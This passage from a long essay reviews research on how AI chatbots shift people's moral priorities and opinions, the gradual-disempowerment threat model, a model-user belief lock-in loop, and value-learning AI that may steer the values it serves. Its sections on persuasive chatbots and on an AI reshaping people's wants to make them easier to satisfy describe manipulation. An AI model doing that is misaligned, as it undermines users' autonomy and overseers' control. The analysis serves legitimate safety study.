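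The groups began with similar scores, so regression to the mean would affect both alike and can't explain why they moved apart. Immediately after the discussions, the people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules than the other group. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53. The other group scored higher on weighing consequences, by 0.98 standard deviations at first and 0.73 two weeks later. This is better evidence of a two-week effect than the Hong Kong experiment. Its main limit is that people returned to the same dilemmas they had discussed, so they may have remembered a good argument about one case without adopting the principle behind it.

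In a further experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 274 Americans judge the dilemmas, either alone or after discussing them with one of the chatbots, and then asked for their views on 11 new policies that the discussions had not covered. The analysis suggests that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. These included both the death penalty and restrictions on gun ownership, so the chatbot did not simply move people to the left or the right. The researchers had predicted a general wariness of new policies, on the theory that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer not to act. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such effect.

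These policy results are estimates of an indirect effect, the part of the difference that occurred through people's moral inclinations. They depend on the assumption that nothing else connects those inclinations with views on policy. The participants also gave their views in the same session, so we can't tell from the experiment how long any wider effect lasts.

### A chatbot with instructions not to steer

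Each of these chatbots argued for a position, but most people who ask an assistant for help with a decision want it to help them think. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied this more ordinary use in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice to the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

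Each dilemma involved a conflict between personal goals and obligations to other people. In one, taking a better-paid job would mean leaving a city that the person and their partner both liked. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the last, a young man who paid half his family's rent and cared for a younger sibling had signed a lease two hours away.

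Nobody used AI in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, promote any values or settle the question. The other 50 people saw the same screen but read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

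Because the control group also read AI-written text, the comparison measures what conversation adds to reading. It does not separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the roughly four extra minutes it took. Someone who spent those minutes thinking alone might have changed in the same way.

### How the questionnaire measures values

The questionnaire is a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. It describes 57 people by what they care about, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The descriptions cover 19 values, most of which fall into four groups: openness to change (such as independence and new experiences), self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition), and self-transcendence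 (such as care for other people and for nature).

Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 descriptions into three sets of 19 and used a different set in each round, so nobody could repeat an answer from memory. They also subtracted each person's average rating from her scores. Someone who gives every description a 5 and someone who gives every description a 3 have the same priorities, and the subtraction makes their scores equal. The main measure was then

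F = (4·O + 3·E) / 7 − (5·C + 5·T) / 10

where O, E, C and T are a person's scores for openness, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and the numbers reflect how many descriptions each group has. A positive F means that she puts personal goals above social ones. For example, someone with O = 0.2, E = −0.6, C = −0.1 and T = 0.5 has an F of about −0.34, which is close to where the participants began on average.

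After the conversations, F had risen more among people who talked to a chatbot than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the end of the next round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

About a third of this narrowing of the gap came from the control group, whose score kept rising slowly. The people who had talked to a chatbot kept part of their shift, but those who had only read a text ended up in much the same place, so we can't attribute the remaining shift to the conversation.

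Nearly all of the shift came from people giving more weight to self-enhancement values such as achievement. Their raw ratings of care for others hardly changed. How much they liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. Their advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But the researchers found no sign that people became more alike in their advice or in how they ranked their values.

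It is not clear why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that such models reflect the priorities of Western, educated and rich populations, which tend to emphasise personal goals. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and the participants were American. Another possible explanation is that in each dilemma somebody wants advice about their own life, so a conversation about it may naturally dwell on what that person wants.

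### Why the two results are hard to compare

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's instructions | Move each rating towards the middle | Support reasoning without recommending anything |
| Control group | Chatted about an unrelated topic | Read AI-written text on the same dilemma |
| What people rated | The same acts each time | Different descriptions of people each time |
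| Immediate result | A shift in the intended direction | A shift towards personal goals |
| Later result | Still present after two weeks, but partly open to another explanation | Nearly gone by the next task |

People's priorities can evidently shift even when the chatbot isn't instructed to shift them. This bears on the correct-objective test, because the researchers asked for balanced help and the participants got something that looked like it. A model that draws attention to achievement arguably isn't balanced, and so has failed to follow its instructions. But developers could correct this only if they noticed it, and they wouldn't have noticed it from the prompt or the users' favourable ratings.

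However, I would not call the result a change in values, because values are lasting principles and this shift faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish a person's hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment. A temporary shift can still have lasting results. If talking to an assistant about a job offer in another city shifts Anna's priorities and she accepts it that evening, she will still live far from her mother after her priorities return to normal.

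The Hong Kong chatbot, by contrast, did what its designers intended, which was not what its users had asked for, so better engineering would only have made it more persuasive. The experiment is evidence of what a company or government could do on purpose.

The experiments can't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and accidental influence doesn't, because they also differ in what they measured. A person who remembers deciding that the manager wasn't so bad can repeat that verdict two weeks later, which will look like a lasting change. But someone who faces a new dilemma and a new set of descriptions has no earlier verdict to repeat. A fair comparison would require giving both kinds of chatbot to people from the same population and using both kinds of measure.

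Deliberate attempts to shift people's general dispositions can have effects that last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise without AI whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI system increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The effect was moderate (0.41 standard deviations) and just as large after two weeks. Many people would welcome such a change, so the fact that a shift lasts doesn't show that it is harmful.

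### How long persuasion lasts

The largest body of evidence on durability concerns political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. They moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000.

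In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment that Hackenburg also led, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after one month. Together, these results suggest that most, but not quite all, of the effect of a single conversation disappears over several months.

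Effects on behaviour may not last as long. In another part of the 2026 study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser. Those who talked to the AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation.

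These are changes in attitudes to policies, and most of them probably began as changes in belief. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and across persuaders the number of claims predicted how far people moved. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the systems to human speed and length, the number fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. In terms of the Boltzmann model, a person who hears 37 claims about a policy may expect different results from it (a change in E) while still wanting the same things (the same U). But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so many people who kept their values may have ended up supporting policies that serve those values badly.

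### What repeated conversations might do

Ruth consults her assistant every week, but nearly all of these experiments tested a single conversation or session. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for longer studies that could reveal whether repetition strengthens an effect or makes people used to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave this question open. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset that could help answer it, containing persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI systems in four waves.

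A simple calculation indicates why repetition matters. Suppose each conversation shifts a person by s points in the same direction, and a fraction r of her total shift remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, her shift at the end of each one approaches

s / (1 − r)

If each conversation shifts values by 1 point (s = 1) and a tenth of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation (r = 0.1), the total levels off at about 1.1 points, so a year of use shifts values little more than a single conversation does. If nine tenths survive (r = 0.9), the total levels off at 10 points. r depends on how quickly the effect fades and how often people use the system, and no experiment has measured it for values.

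The calculation assumes that people never tire of the influence and that the conversations all push the same way. For most users the second assumption seems doubtful, because they ask about many different things. But the experiment with thinking partners found a common direction across three companies' models, so switching between assistants might not cancel the effect. (What happens when millions of people receive the same push is a further question.)

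### What a study of lasting value change would have to measure

In such a study, researchers would need to ask about principles as well as cases. To find out whether a planning assistant had changed Anna's values, they could ask about her own Sundays, but also what grown children owe their parents and how she would judge a friend who moved away from a sick father. They would also have to ask about her factual beliefs, such as how lonely she thinks her mother is, to tell a new belief from a new value.

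Researchers would need to measure each participant's values several times before the participant starts using the assistant, because people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them, as Keswani and colleagues found with kidney allocation. Averaging several early answers gives a steadier baseline and reduces regression to the mean. The control groups should include people who use no assistant, and people who think about the same subjects alone or with a friend for as long as the other participants spend with the assistant.

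The study would have to be large. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4, like the immediate shift that Rahman and colleagues found, would take about 100 people per group. If only 14 per cent of that effect lasted, the share that lasted in the follow-up on political attitudes, d would be 0.056 and each group would need about 5,000. A small study that finds no lasting change is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Researchers would also have to measure again some time after people stopped using the assistant, because the shift may last only while frequent conversations keep renewing it.

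The researchers could not tell from any of these measurements whether a change was harmful. To judge that, they could ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome or resist, then compare the answers with the changes that occurred. To apply Ammann's criterion, they would also need to find out whether people noticed the change as it happened and could have stopped it.

The researchers would also have to vary the assistant's objective to distinguish the risk from value change from the risk of misspecified objectives. They could give one group an assistant trained on users' approval, a second group an equally capable assistant trained to respect the values its users had stated at the start, and a third group no assistant. If only the first group's values drifted, a better objective would be enough to prevent the harm. If the first two groups drifted equally far from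 the values they had wanted to keep, and the third did not drift, developers would need some other remedy.

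## Changes in culture that no single AI system aims at

The researchers in such a study could keep the control group from using assistants, but they couldn't shield it from the culture that other people's assistants help to make. Suppose AI systems wrote many of the songs, films and advice columns around Anna, and these gradually changed what people think grown children owe their parents. The control group would be exposed to the same works, so its members' values might drift as far as everyone else's. In that case, the comparison would show no effect. The researchers might also find that every assistant had pursued the right objective.

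### How culture could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They start from the idea that these institutions serve people both because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and listen to them, and it would lose much of that reason if machines did the work.

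Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A custom lasts only if people remember it, follow it and teach it to their children, so one that ruins the families who follow it tends to lose followers. This protection is weak, since slavery lasted thousands of years, but it gives some advantage to customs that people can live with.

The advantage shrinks as AI systems take over making and spreading culture. A human advice columnist has a family and hears from readers who regret taking her advice. An AI system can write a thousand versions of the column in a night, and a publisher can keep whichever version people forward most. Other systems may then summarise it, recommend it and train on it without anybody reading it. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, describes a culture increasingly shaped by communication between machines, and a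 loss of human control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

Whatever spreads best becomes most common, whether or not it helps anyone live well, and nobody has to intend this. Much like the real-time objective in the formal model of Bob and his assistant, a market for songs and columns rewards what people like at the moment, including tastes they acquired from earlier songs and columns. The assistant's designers could have chosen a different objective, but a market has no designer who could do the same.

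Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. One of them worries most that the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible will prevail, since people who accept it will not resist the handover in politics or at work either.

### Why correct objectives may not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent this. Most AI systems are developed and run by organisations, which may serve people less well than they seem to. If a company's AI system writes clickbait, the owners get what they want but the readers don't, so the company's objective is misspecified in the same way as the video app's.

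A fault is harder to find when each system also serves its users. In Anna's town, a care home asks an AI system for an honest leaflet about its nurses, an employer asks for a rota that covers Sundays, a songwriter asks for help with a song about leaving home, and hundreds of sons and daughters ask for help with a crowded week. They all get what they asked for and are happy with it. Ten years later, far fewer people in the town think they owe their parents regular visits, although most would have been sorry to hear this at the start. If that is a harm, correct objectives were not enough to prevent it. The townspeople would also have had to reach an agreement, as they might about traffic or noise.

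Whether this is a failure of alignment again depends on how alignment is defined. Jan Kulveit grants that gradual disempowerment involves misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He denies that it does under a more common definition, in which an aligned system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

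A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, though not in Christiano's sense, would solve the problem. In the plainest sense, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. That would not have helped Anna's town, where people could have switched off any of the systems but had no reason to.

### Whether people would let it happen

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the paper, one reader thought that power would more probably end up with a few people than with nobody, because if AI-run companies still pay their shareholders, the shareholders can spend the money on whatever they value. The reader also couldn't see how better AI entertainment would deceive people so thoroughly that no politician could win votes by opposing the trend, and asked for a story in which each step is plausible. A co-author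 replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if AI systems stayed reasonably well aligned and no major war broke out, but didn't provide such a story. Values could still change in the reader's scenario, because shareholders also get their values from the surrounding culture.

Tom Davidson, responding to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects people who keep their wealth to keep their cultural influence too. Kulveit replied that economists usually treat consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely forms them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people who have almost no money but influence what some very rich Americans think. Davidson noted that the comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike the people running those accounts, will have human owners. However, owning a system that writes popular songs doesn't let someone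 choose what a generation of listeners will care about, and an owner who gave up some popularity to protect listeners' values might lose those listeners to a competitor.

Another reader compared AI-made culture with the reading habits of Louis XVI's court, which read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI could end such shortages of good writing. If a small share of resources is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, groups that want to keep humans in charge could compete with 1 per cent of the resources against the other 99, and people would choose whichever content appealed to them more. This reasoning assumes that people's tastes don't change while they choose. If ninety-nine columns in a hundred treat family duty as a burden, readers may come to find the remaining one old-fashioned, even if it is just as well written.

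Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out people who interpret what is happening, organise and resist, so in their account society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He expects anticipation of very advanced AI alone to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology exists.

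The objection applies better to jobs than to values. Workers who lose their jobs know it and can organise, but people whose values have drifted may see nothing to object to. In Anna's town, any opposition would have to come from those who had changed least. It would help them that, as Jedlička mentions, societies adopt technology at different speeds, because people could then compare their lives with those in a town where families still visit on Sundays.

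Davidson also argues for postponing work on gradual disempowerment. An AI takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas people could watch a gradual change, learn from it, and use powerful AI to deal with it. This argument is good for harms that people still recognise as harms, but weaker for a change in values, because the people who eventually study the change may already approve of it.

### A loop between users and a language model

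*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies one way a population's views could become fixed. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop makes people's views more alike and more certain, until even good evidence against those views has little effect.

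In their formal model, one language model and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each of them makes a new measurement, which contains some error. Each also has a combined belief, which takes in what others report. People consult the language model but not one another. The certainty of these beliefs changes as follows:

q_person(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂ · q_model(t)

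q_model(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₁ · [sum of q_person(t) over all N − 1 people]

Here p is the certainty that comes from one's own measurements, and q is the certainty of the combined belief. The language model multiplies each person's stated certainty by λ₁, and each person multiplies the model's by λ₂. People go wrong because they treat the model's answer as independent evidence, when it partly repeats what they and others have already told it.

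Suppose 100 people and a chatbot are estimating how often grown children in their country visit their parents. The true average is 12 times a year, but by bad luck everyone's first observations average 10. Each observation counts as one unit of evidence, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2. The chatbot takes 0.2 units from each person, or 20 in all, and reports an average of 10. Each person multiplies those 20 units by 0.2, so the report gives her 4 units of apparent evidence that the average is 10. Those 4 units become 16 after a second round trip and 1,024 after a fifth, though she has made only about ten new observations of her own in that time. Later observations circulate too, but they have had less time to multiply, so the group becomes very sure of a figure that is too low.

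If both weights are 0.05, the first unit comes back as a quarter of a unit, then as a sixteenth. New observations then outweigh the amount that comes back, and the estimate moves towards 12.

Each round trip multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs settle on the truth if and only if this factor is at most 1. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for a person's private estimate, but that estimate always approaches the truth in this model, so the theorem must be about the combined belief.) With 100 people and one language model, values just above 0.1 for both weights are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition.

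The condition for lock-in is weak largely because the language model adds up people's opinions as if they were independent. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning that each person trusts the language model more than herself. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a chatbot with many millions of users doesn't automatically exceed the threshold. They leave open how far fact-checking, or abilities AI systems acquire without human data, would counteract the loop.

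The proof concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value. A mistaken belief that most people rarely visit their parents might weaken Anna's sense of duty, but it isn't itself a change in her values. It may be impossible to measure what children owe their parents. In that case, no observations would move a group away from its early opinions, but it would also be hard to say that the group had settled on the wrong answer.

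### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and reported a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and updated their views after consulting it. On all four topics, which included falling populations and campaign finance, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The paper shows the full distribution for one topic, on which opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

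The simulated people received no new evidence about the topics, and the researchers told them how far to trust the authority. Since one language model played every part, its tendencies may also have drawn the opinions together. The paper reports that some simulated people moved to more hedged positions, and that how often they did so depended on the language model used. The simulation therefore shows how the loop could run, but not how strong it is among real people.

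For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated use, extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity was

D = 1 − log(E[T / T_uv]) / log(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, T_uv is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts u and v, and E is the average over such pairs. If the concepts in users' messages have nothing in common, D is 1, and if they are all the same, D is 0. The main analysis covered only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

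The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. If new versions train on what people wrote under the influence of older ones, the trend in diversity should turn downwards at those dates. On the main measure, it did all three times. For the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo, however, only two of the six measures showed a statistically clear downturn, and one pointed upwards.

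Among the heaviest users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant for only two of them and not for the main one (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and call the evidence preliminary. The conversations also show what people asked about, which is only loosely related to what they value. A user who stops asking about religion may have lost interest in it or found another use for the chatbot.

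Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Either would give better evidence of how the chatbot affects its users. To test the whole feedback loop between users and models, a company would also have to keep the groups apart and train later models separately on what each group wrote.

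### Whether AI adds anything but speed

Technology changed people's values long before AI. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, points out that hunter-gatherers would have disliked much about the farming societies that replaced theirs, including slavery and inequality. He thinks farming and the economy changed first, and values largely changed in response. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He therefore objects to describing AI as making humanity lose control of its future, since earlier people had little control over theirs.

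Someone in the same discussion countered that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such cultural differences can matter and last, but thought technology explains more over very long periods. He also said the AI revolution could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by those of hunter-gatherers. His argument is about whether people are losing a freedom they once had, and he doesn't claim the danger is small.

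The economist Robin Hanson is more dismissive. He expects machines to outcompete people for jobs but doesn't see how this greatly increases the problem of value drift, because human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. AI systems could in principle have any values, but he expects them to take on social roles close to those of humans in the shorter run. He accepts that AI may bring faster change, and that faster drift is worse for people who care more about the fairly near future than the very distant one.

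Hanson also questions what drifts, in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*. Drift sounds alarming if values are the fixed anchors of decision theory, but he says people who talk about their values often mean less stable things, such as the symbols a faction rallies around. So if people in Anna's town have only stopped saying "family first", their values may not have changed. It would be a more important change if they no longer felt that they had failed a parent whom nobody visits.

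The speed of cultural change can matter a good deal, even if the process is old. Suppose that each time people pass on an idea, one version gains 5 per cent on its rival. If it begins with 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half after about 94 rounds. That takes more than 2,300 years if parents pass the idea to their children every 25 years, but less than two years if people and AI systems rewrite and share it every week. A new norm about raising children would still take about twenty years to show its full effects, so it would become common long before people could see the damage.

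One reply to Hanson, which Garfinkel makes, is that biology has so far kept human values within limits. He thinks biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share this bias. That is a good reason to worry about AI systems that gain influence and have their own goals. It is less relevant to changes in people's values, because a culture made by AI would still have to take hold in human brains (unless people alter those brains or their genes). But the biological limits offer little comfort, since every slave-owning society in history fell within them.

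If Garfinkel and Hanson are right that value drift is much older than AI, this counts against treating it as a form of misspecified objectives, because farming, for example, changed human values without having an objective that anyone could misspecify. Their argument is a reason to doubt that AI deserves special attention from people who worry about values, but it gives no reason to think that correcting AI systems' objectives would stop the drift.

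### What intent-aligned assistants would do

Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that the danger would remain if developers could cheaply align every assistant with its user. They reason that people don't want bad things to happen. Anna could ask her assistant where the town is heading and, if she disliked the answer, ask what to do about it. The assistant might even help her and her neighbours find new ways to cooperate.

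One commenter countered this with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an assistant that follows people's preferences "will not create new wisdom from thin air" if they have none to begin with. Preferences also conflict. Anna may want to keep her sense of duty and also want to avoid thinking about her mother this week. If the assistant follows the second wish fifty weeks in a row, she may come to regret it, but her regret wouldn't prove that the assistant was misaligned, because it followed her preferences faithfully.

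Developers could train assistants to favour the wishes that people hold on reflection. The commenter thought this would be good, but noted that such an assistant would deliberately make its users wiser, so the users would no longer be fully in control. An essayist who had written earlier about people's conflicting values replied that building on such values could lead almost anywhere, including to very bad outcomes, although existing AI systems sometimes do it surprisingly sensibly.

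Faithful assistants would probably slow some of the change. They could filter out clickbait for users who asked them to, and Tomašev and colleagues' simulation suggests that personal assistants may pull people back towards their earlier values. But the care home, the employer and the songwriter have faithful assistants too, which let them produce more persuasive material faster. Assistants may also push people in a common direction, as the three companies' models did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. If a million people are each pushed one point, the average moves by about a thousandth of a point when the directions are random and by a full point when they are all the same.

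People would also differ in how much they followed their assistants' advice. Adapting an argument of Christiano's, one commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that people who ignored the advice would lose influence and people who took it would keep theirs, so humanity would lose some control once, but not all of it. The commenter conceded that the loss could be a hundredfold if only 1 per cent of people listened. This would also select among values, because those that lasted would be the values of people comfortable taking advice from machines. A community that distrusts such advice on principle might lose its way of life even if none of its members changed their minds.

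Assistants that only serve individuals would have trouble helping Anna's town, because each resident had good reasons for each request. They would help more if the residents allowed them to pool some information. In January, the assistants could ask people which customs they would be sorry to lose, and tell them later if a custom that many had named was disappearing. The residents could then decide together whether to keep it. They would have to agree to this arrangement in advance and trust whoever ran it not to favour some customs over others.

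## Future technology that could alter human motives directly

Anna's neighbours can agree on which customs to keep partly because human nature changes slowly. Her grandchildren will hear different songs and read different advice columns, but they will probably start life with much the same capacity for affection and guilt as she did. Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, expects advanced AI to remove this limit on how fast human nature can change. In *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, he asks readers to suppose that alignment has succeeded and people have built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that wants whatever humanity wants. He argues that we could still "lose everything", because this system would also help people change what they want.

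He had made the argument at greater length in December 2023, in *The Mutable Values Problem in Value Learning and CEV*, part of his series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to guide AI by people's idealised wishes.

Dearnaley argues that solving alignment would not remove the risk of value change. He also worries about misaligned AI and doesn't claim that value change is the greater danger. He puts the probability that human values eventually change beyond recognition, for no good reason, at roughly 50 per cent, a personal judgment not based on any calculation. He doesn't go higher because people might correct a few faults in human nature and then stop.

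### What can already change people's motives

The posts describe several ways to change human motives, some much further developed than others. Dearnaley expects tailored persuasion to matter as soon as superintelligence exists. Today's chatbots can out-persuade experts in a single conversation, but most of their effect on political opinions fades within months. A system that could permanently change someone's principles by talking to her is still speculative.

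Drugs can already change what people crave. Semaglutide (Ozempic) makes people feel full sooner. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported that low doses also reduced craving for alcohol in a nine-week trial of 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Participants drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. Other drugs create new urges by accident. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which imitate a chemical messenger in the brain. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with the disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists had an impulse-control disorder such as compulsive gambling, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Dearnaley imagines drugs that could turn every human drive up or down, but nothing like that exists. Semaglutide and the dopamine agonists also act on appetites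 and impulses, which are not values as we have defined them, since a patient who starts gambling may still think gambling is wrong.

Doctors use gene editing to treat a small number of diseases. Regulators first approved a treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR in 2023, for inherited blood disorders. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease a treatment designed to correct his own mutation in his liver cells. Neither treatment is meant to change what patients want or the genes they pass on. Heritable editing is possible in principle. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. But behavioural traits generally depend on upbringing and on many genetic variants, each with a small effect, and nobody knows which edits would make a child more loyal or less cruel.

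Most brain interfaces now in trials read brain signals so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or produce speech. Deep brain stimulation instead delivers small currents to the brain through implanted electrodes, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and sometimes severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch patient who became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash after receiving this treatment. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

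The patient is a real counterpart to Daniel, Elsa and Finley, who came to love jazz by different routes. However, his doctors did not intend the change and could not have chosen the singer. Dearnaley suggests that a small group of neurons in each person's brain represents the actress Jennifer Aniston, and that "a little wiring" could make anyone her fan. Nobody can do this, and a surgeon who found the cells that respond to her picture would still not know how to make someone a fan.

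His argument requires that people be able to change principles as well as cravings, deliberately and on a large scale. He expects this at most a few decades after superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would speed up biology that much has reason to put the probability well below his 50 per cent.

### An AI system that follows the values it helps to change

The 2023 post discusses value learners, which are AI systems that aim to act on human values, whatever those turn out to be, and that study people to find out.

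An intelligent agent normally protects its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. A value learner has no such reason to protect human values, because its goal is to satisfy whatever values people have. Dearnaley compares it to a person whose goal is to wear the latest fashions, and who regularly replaces her wardrobe without changing that goal. Likewise, an AI system can give people what they want, change what they want in the process, and then satisfy the new wants, succeeding by its own standard at every stage. It may even have a reason to steer people towards wants that are simple and easy to satisfy.

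This resembles the real-time objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but with a whole population instead of Bob. Dearnaley compares it to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane on its bonnet points, even though the car's motion affects the vane.

Engineers may be able to remove the system's incentive to steer people. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that already have some values while they are learning others, and so may manipulate what they learn. He reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over possible utility functions, but adds that this design may be too restrictive. The loop can continue even without that incentive, because people may ask for the changes themselves, and the system would still help and then adopt their new values.

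AI systems that follow instructions would avoid only part of the problem, though one commenter in a related LessWrong discussion thought they would avoid it. The commenter noted that AI companies don't necessarily want systems that work out humanity's values. But even if a company told its system never to extrapolate anyone's values, parents could still instruct it to design a gene therapy that made their children less aggressive.

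Dearnaley considers several ways to break the loop. The AI system could follow the values people would have had without AI, which is the natural-shifts objective, but he thinks nobody could work out what those values were once AI had affected everything. Even chess programs, which are much simpler, have changed how people play chess and what they think of it. The system could instead follow the values people held just before superintelligence, but those people had hardly thought about gene editing or copying minds into computers, so their opinions on these would be a poor guide. It could also follow an average of people's values over a long period, but that would only slow the change.

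### How changes that people endorse add up

Dearnaley illustrates the first steps with psychopathy, which he supposes is mainly genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people, though he admits he isn't qualified to judge the evidence. In his scenario, once doctors can safely edit the genes involved, most people want every affected baby treated because they fear psychopaths. Within a few generations, no psychopaths are left. An AI system that adds up everyone's values then no longer counts the psychopaths' point of view, so the change has also altered the standard by which the system judges later changes. Dearnaley feels uneasy about this but thinks he would agree to it.

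People might next edit the tendency to see enemies in war as less than human, and then edit other tendencies. Each generation approves of its own edit based on the values it holds at the time, but the first generation may reject the final result.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose we could score how closely two generations' values resemble each other, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. Each generation scores 0.95 against the one before, and its changes are independent of all earlier changes. After n generations, resemblance to the first is

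0.95ⁿ

This is about 0.49 after 14 generations (350 years, at 25 years per generation) and 0.10 after 45 generations (1,125 years). The calculation is only an illustration. Dearnaley doesn't make it, and nobody has measured how closely one generation's values resemble another's.

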